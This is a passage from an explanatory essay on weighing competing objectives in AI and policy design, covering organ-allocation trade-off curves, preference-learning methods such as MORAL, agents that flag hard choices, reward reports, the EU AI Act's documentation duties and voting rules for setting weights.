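| C | 1,020 | 8 |

These numbers are invented to show how to read such a curve. Policymakers can drop C, because B is better on both measures. To choose between A and B, they must decide whether reducing the variance from 10 to 6 is worth ten more deaths a year. The question is hard, but a patient or a politician can understand it. The setting that produces B might be a penalty of some fraction of a point per mile, which would mean little to either of them.

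A trade-off curve covers only the rules that researchers simulate and the outcomes they record. In February 2020 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs organ allocation in the United States, began distributing livers within circles around the donor's hospital. *US Population Size and Outcomes of Adults on Liver Transplant Waiting Lists* reports the criticism that these circles ignore population. A circle with a radius of 150 nautical miles around Philadelphia takes in the whole mid-Atlantic region, while one around Salt Lake City covers mostly sparsely populated land. If a curve leaves out circles that adjust for population, a critic who wants them needs researchers to simulate that rule, because no point on the existing curve represents it.

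The final rule may still be a weighted sum. In 2018 the OPTN began moving all its policies towards "continuous distribution", and *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* describes a tool for exploring the trade-offs within that model. According to *Policy Optimization for Dynamic Heart Transplant Allocation* (2025), such a system already allocates lungs nationwide, ranking patients by a linear score. The advantage over ordinary tuning is that people can first compare the deaths, distances and inequalities and choose the results they want, and analysts can then look for weights that produce them.

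### Asking people during training

Calculating every Pareto-optimal policy can take a lot of computation. *MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) instead searches for one suitable policy, using answers to questions asked while the agent trains.

Their method starts with demonstrations from several people who may disagree. It infers a separate reward function from each person's behaviour, then divides each function by the return of an agent that imitates that person, so that a reward on a large scale does not dominate. A designer can add an ordinary task reward to the list. The method combines these rewards in a weighted sum and keeps a probability distribution over the weights instead of fixing them. The agent trains on the average weights, a person chooses between two of its runs, and the method updates the distribution based on that choice.

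Suppose one demonstrator helps people and another cleans floors, and the weight on helping is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, with the rest on cleaning. The agent shows a person two runs. In the first, three people are helped and one floor is cleaned; in the second, one person is helped and three floors are cleaned. If the weight on helping is 0.8, the runs score 2.6 and 1.4, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 77% chance that the person prefers the first. If the weight is 0.2, the chance is 23%. If the person picks the first run, the probability that the weight is 0.8 rises from 50% to 77%, and the average weight on helping rises from 0.5 to 0.66.

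The method looks for pairs of runs on which plausible weights disagree. Comparing a run that has three of each with a run that has one of each would not help distinguish the weights here, because both weights favour the first run equally.

Peschl and colleagues tested the method in two simulated grids. In one, the agent earned reward for fighting a fire, while six lost people needed an escort. The demonstrations showed an agent that only rescued people, and the answers ranked rescue above firefighting. After 25 answers, the agent rescued 5.8 people on average and scored 40 for firefighting. A standard method that learns one reward model from comparisons alone rescued 5.6 people but scored only 12 for firefighting after 1,000 answers. Peschl and colleagues gave it the extra answers to compensate for having neither the demonstrations nor the task reward.

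In the second grid, the agent could deliver packages, help people or clean, and it broke any vase it walked into. The two demonstrators disagreed about helping and cleaning, but both avoided the vases. Peschl and colleagues then trained an agent on the two inferred rewards and, when asked to compare runs, always preferred the one with more broken vases. The agent still learned to break fewer. The weights cannot be negative, so no mixture of two rewards that both discourage breaking vases can encourage it. This protection depends on every demonstrator behaving safely. If one of them had deliberately broken vases, a hostile respondent could have moved the weight towards that person's reward.

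All the answers came from programs that followed a known rule, and people are less consistent. When Peschl and colleagues replaced 10% of the answers with random ones, the agent's behaviour matched the intended priorities much less closely.

The method also does not settle the disagreement between the demonstrators. Peschl and colleagues acknowledge that one expert decides which trade-off the agent makes. If two people with opposite views took turns in the example above, their answers would cancel and the weight would return to 0.5, which might be a fair compromise but is not what either of them would have chosen.

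### Agents that flag hard choices

Each of these methods ends with a single policy, even where no option is better than the others. Wang argues that optimisers miss such cases, so he proposes an agent with several reward functions, each with slightly different weights. The agent prefers an option only if all the functions rank it first. If they all score the options as equal, it is indifferent. If they disagree, it flags the choice as hard.

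The idea comes from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a hard choice to a split jury. On their account, two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one.

Suppose weights of 0.4 and 0.6 on the first patient are both permissible in the earlier choice between treatment plans (10, 0) and (0, 10). The first plan scores 4 under the 0.4 weight and 6 under the 0.6 weight, and the second plan scores 6 and 4, so the agent flags the choice. If the first plan improves to (10.1, 0), the two weights still rank the plans differently, so the agent passes the small-improvement test. If it improves to (16, 0), it scores higher than the second plan under both weights, and the agent can choose it.

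Someone still has to decide which weights are permissible. The agent would flag the choice between (13, 0) and (0, 10) under the original range, but would choose (13, 0) outright if the range were narrowed to 0.45 to 0.55. A very wide range would make nearly every decision hard. Wang presents the design as an untested concept and expects it to be slower and more expensive than an ordinary agent.

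Once an agent has flagged a choice, it could ask a person. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert's *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* makes a similar suggestion for cautious agents that can find no acceptable action. Wang doubts that human review can be the general answer. It is too slow for driving, and probably for much of trading, healthcare and military use. It suits decisions that are rare and can wait. Picking at random is faster and cheaper, but it weakens the link between the agent's reasons and its choice, which matters for holding the agent accountable.

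Chang gives people a larger role than merely checking the machine's work. In her view, when options are on a par, the reasons found in the world don't settle which one to choose. A person can then commit to one option, and the commitment gives them a reason to prefer it. She therefore wants machines to leave such choices to people, who would be deciding what to stand for.

Wang objects that Chang doesn't say which kinds of AI she means or why a machine must recognise hard choices at all. Chang's proposal also depends on detecting hard choices, which is what Wang's design tries to do. Another difficulty is that commitment seems most natural when people choose for themselves. Sartre's student could commit to the Free French and live with it, but a doctor who commits to helping the first patient has not given the second patient any reason to accept less.

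### Finding a better option

Sometimes a closer look at the options removes the conflict. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) give the example of an arborist and a baker who both want a rare orange. The arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind, so they can divide it in a way that gives each what they value most, even though any gain for one had seemed to be a loss for the other.

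The same can happen to one person with two values. Suppose surgery scores 8 for survival and 4 for comfort, while a drug scores 5 and 6. Choosing between them seems to require weighing comfort against survival. Then the doctor distinguishes two kinds of surgery, equally likely under the original plan: open surgery, which scores 7 and 1, and keyhole surgery, which scores 9 and 7. The averages are still 8 and 4, so the first description was accurate. But keyhole surgery beats both the drug and open surgery on both measures, so it is the best choice under any positive weights.

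London and Mohseni prove that such a refinement has some chance of resolving a dilemma if the range of results the decision-maker considers possible includes a region, however small, in which one of the new options beats all the others on both values. The proof depends almost entirely on this condition, which they call mild, and the theorem does not specify how large the chance is. If the two kinds of surgery had scored (9, 5) and (7, 3), the dilemma would have remained.

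The decision-maker must also be able to choose the finer options. If the patient's anatomy determines which operation is possible, the distinction is useful information but not a new option. Refinement also takes time. London and Mohseni show that, when each round has a fixed cost and the benefits shrink, refinement is worth continuing only until the expected gain falls below the cost.

This gives a designer reason to look for new policies before arguing about weights. A car that brakes more smoothly, for example, may be both safer and more comfortable. Once the designer runs out of such improvements, they still have to make a trade-off among the remaining options.

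### Putting the objective on record

People outside a project can dispute a trade-off only if they know about it. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Gilbert and colleagues propose that developers publish a document stating what a system is meant to optimise, why they chose that objective, who has a say in it and how they evaluate the results. Developers would update the report whenever they changed the system or found that it behaved differently in use. Their worked examples include Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3.

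For a shaped reward, such a report could label each term as an objective or a hint and list the task return separately from the shaped return. It could also express the weights as trade-offs that people can judge. The delivery robot's owner would learn very little from a scratch penalty of 20, but could object after reading that "the robot will scratch a table to save 21 minutes." The proposal is voluntary, though, and a developer can follow it carefully and still choose a bad weight.

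The European Union's AI Act requires technical documentation for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring. Under Annex IV, this documentation must include the main design choices and the reasons for them, "what the system is designed to optimise for", and the relevance of the different parameters. It must also cover trade-offs in the technical solutions developers adopt to meet the Act's requirements.

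A developer could satisfy this wording with a general description, because the annex does not explicitly require numerical weights or the exchange rates they imply. The documentation is for regulators, and the Act does not require developers to publish it. Cars largely fall under separate vehicle rules, so the annex does not directly apply to the driving rewards described earlier.

The duties are also not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2026 to systems in listed high-risk uses and from August 2027 to those in regulated products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that an amending law has moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

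### Letting the public set the weights

Disclosure lets people see what a developer has decided, but gives them no part in the decision. The case for involving them is strongest when a system affects many people who can't opt out. An engineer knows how a liver allocation rule works but has no special authority to decide how many deaths a fairer distribution is worth. Conitzer and colleagues argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers who combine people's judgments should draw on social choice theory, the study of voting and other ways to reach collective decisions. As the Borda count result showed, developers who train on many people's ratings are already combining votes, so they may as well choose the voting rule deliberately.

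The choice of rule affects how easily people can manipulate the result. Suppose five residents share the delivery robot and think a scratch is as bad as 5, 10, 20, 30 and 60 minutes of delay. The average is 25, but the resident who wants 60 can raise it to 60 by claiming to want 235. If the residents use the median instead, the result is 20 whether that resident says 60 or 235. Nobody can gain by lying under the median rule as long as each person wants the result to be as close as possible to their own ideal.

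This works for a single weight, but decisions with several objectives rarely have such a simple structure. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that when three or more options can win, voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under any deterministic voting rule, unless one voter always gets their way. Organisers can also manipulate the outcome by choosing which options and information voters see. Voting on outcomes, such as points on a trade-off curve, at least lets people see what they are choosing. In the earlier example, a vote on the weights alone could have set a rural mother's weight at 1.2 without changing who received a call.

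People can also respond strategically after the decision. *Policy Optimization for Dynamic Heart Transplant Allocation* describes manipulability as a widespread problem in the current US heart system. That system changed in 2018 to help patients at high risk of dying, including those on short-term mechanical heart support. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* reports that the use of such support has since risen, and that differences between hospitals may have made access less equal. A published score gives doctors a reason to favour treatments that raise it, though the rise alone does not prove that they were gaming the rules.

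Another objection is that a majority may choose unfairly. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* argues that public preferences can't settle the matter alone, because patients deserve equal treatment whatever their sex, ethnicity or income. It discusses a proposal by Robert Veatch, a founder of medical ethics, to rank such principles above maximising benefit. In practice, this would combine two of the methods above, setting limits that no vote can override and letting the public choose among the policies that satisfy them.

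Similar limits can protect regions. *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation* (2026) shows that sharing organs to maximise total welfare can leave some regions worse off than if they had kept their own. It therefore requires that every region benefit enough to take part, and calculates a nearly optimal mixture of priority lists under that constraint. The mixture becomes a single list, and a lottery at registration assigns each patient to a tier. The constraint in effect gives each region a veto. Whether to protect other groups in the same way, such as patients with a rare blood type, is another value choice.

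Consultation also takes time and money. *Ethics-by-design* (2022) presents a framework that combines ethical theory, data and stakeholders' views, using organ allocation as its example. Such work needs simulations, experts and people willing to study the results. The effort makes sense for a national organ policy, but a company could hardly repeat it every time it adjusts a chatbot's length penalty. It could instead consult people on the few trade-offs that affect them most and leave the rest to engineers.

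The US reform shows how long the process can take. It began in 2018, and the OPTN published a preliminary list of patient features for the heart score after public comment in 2024. According to *Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation* (2026), nobody had proposed weights for that score by early 2026. Technical and administrative work may account for much of the delay, so the timeline doesn't show how much time public comment alone adds. Meanwhile, the old rules still determine who gets a heart, and they contain trade-offs too.
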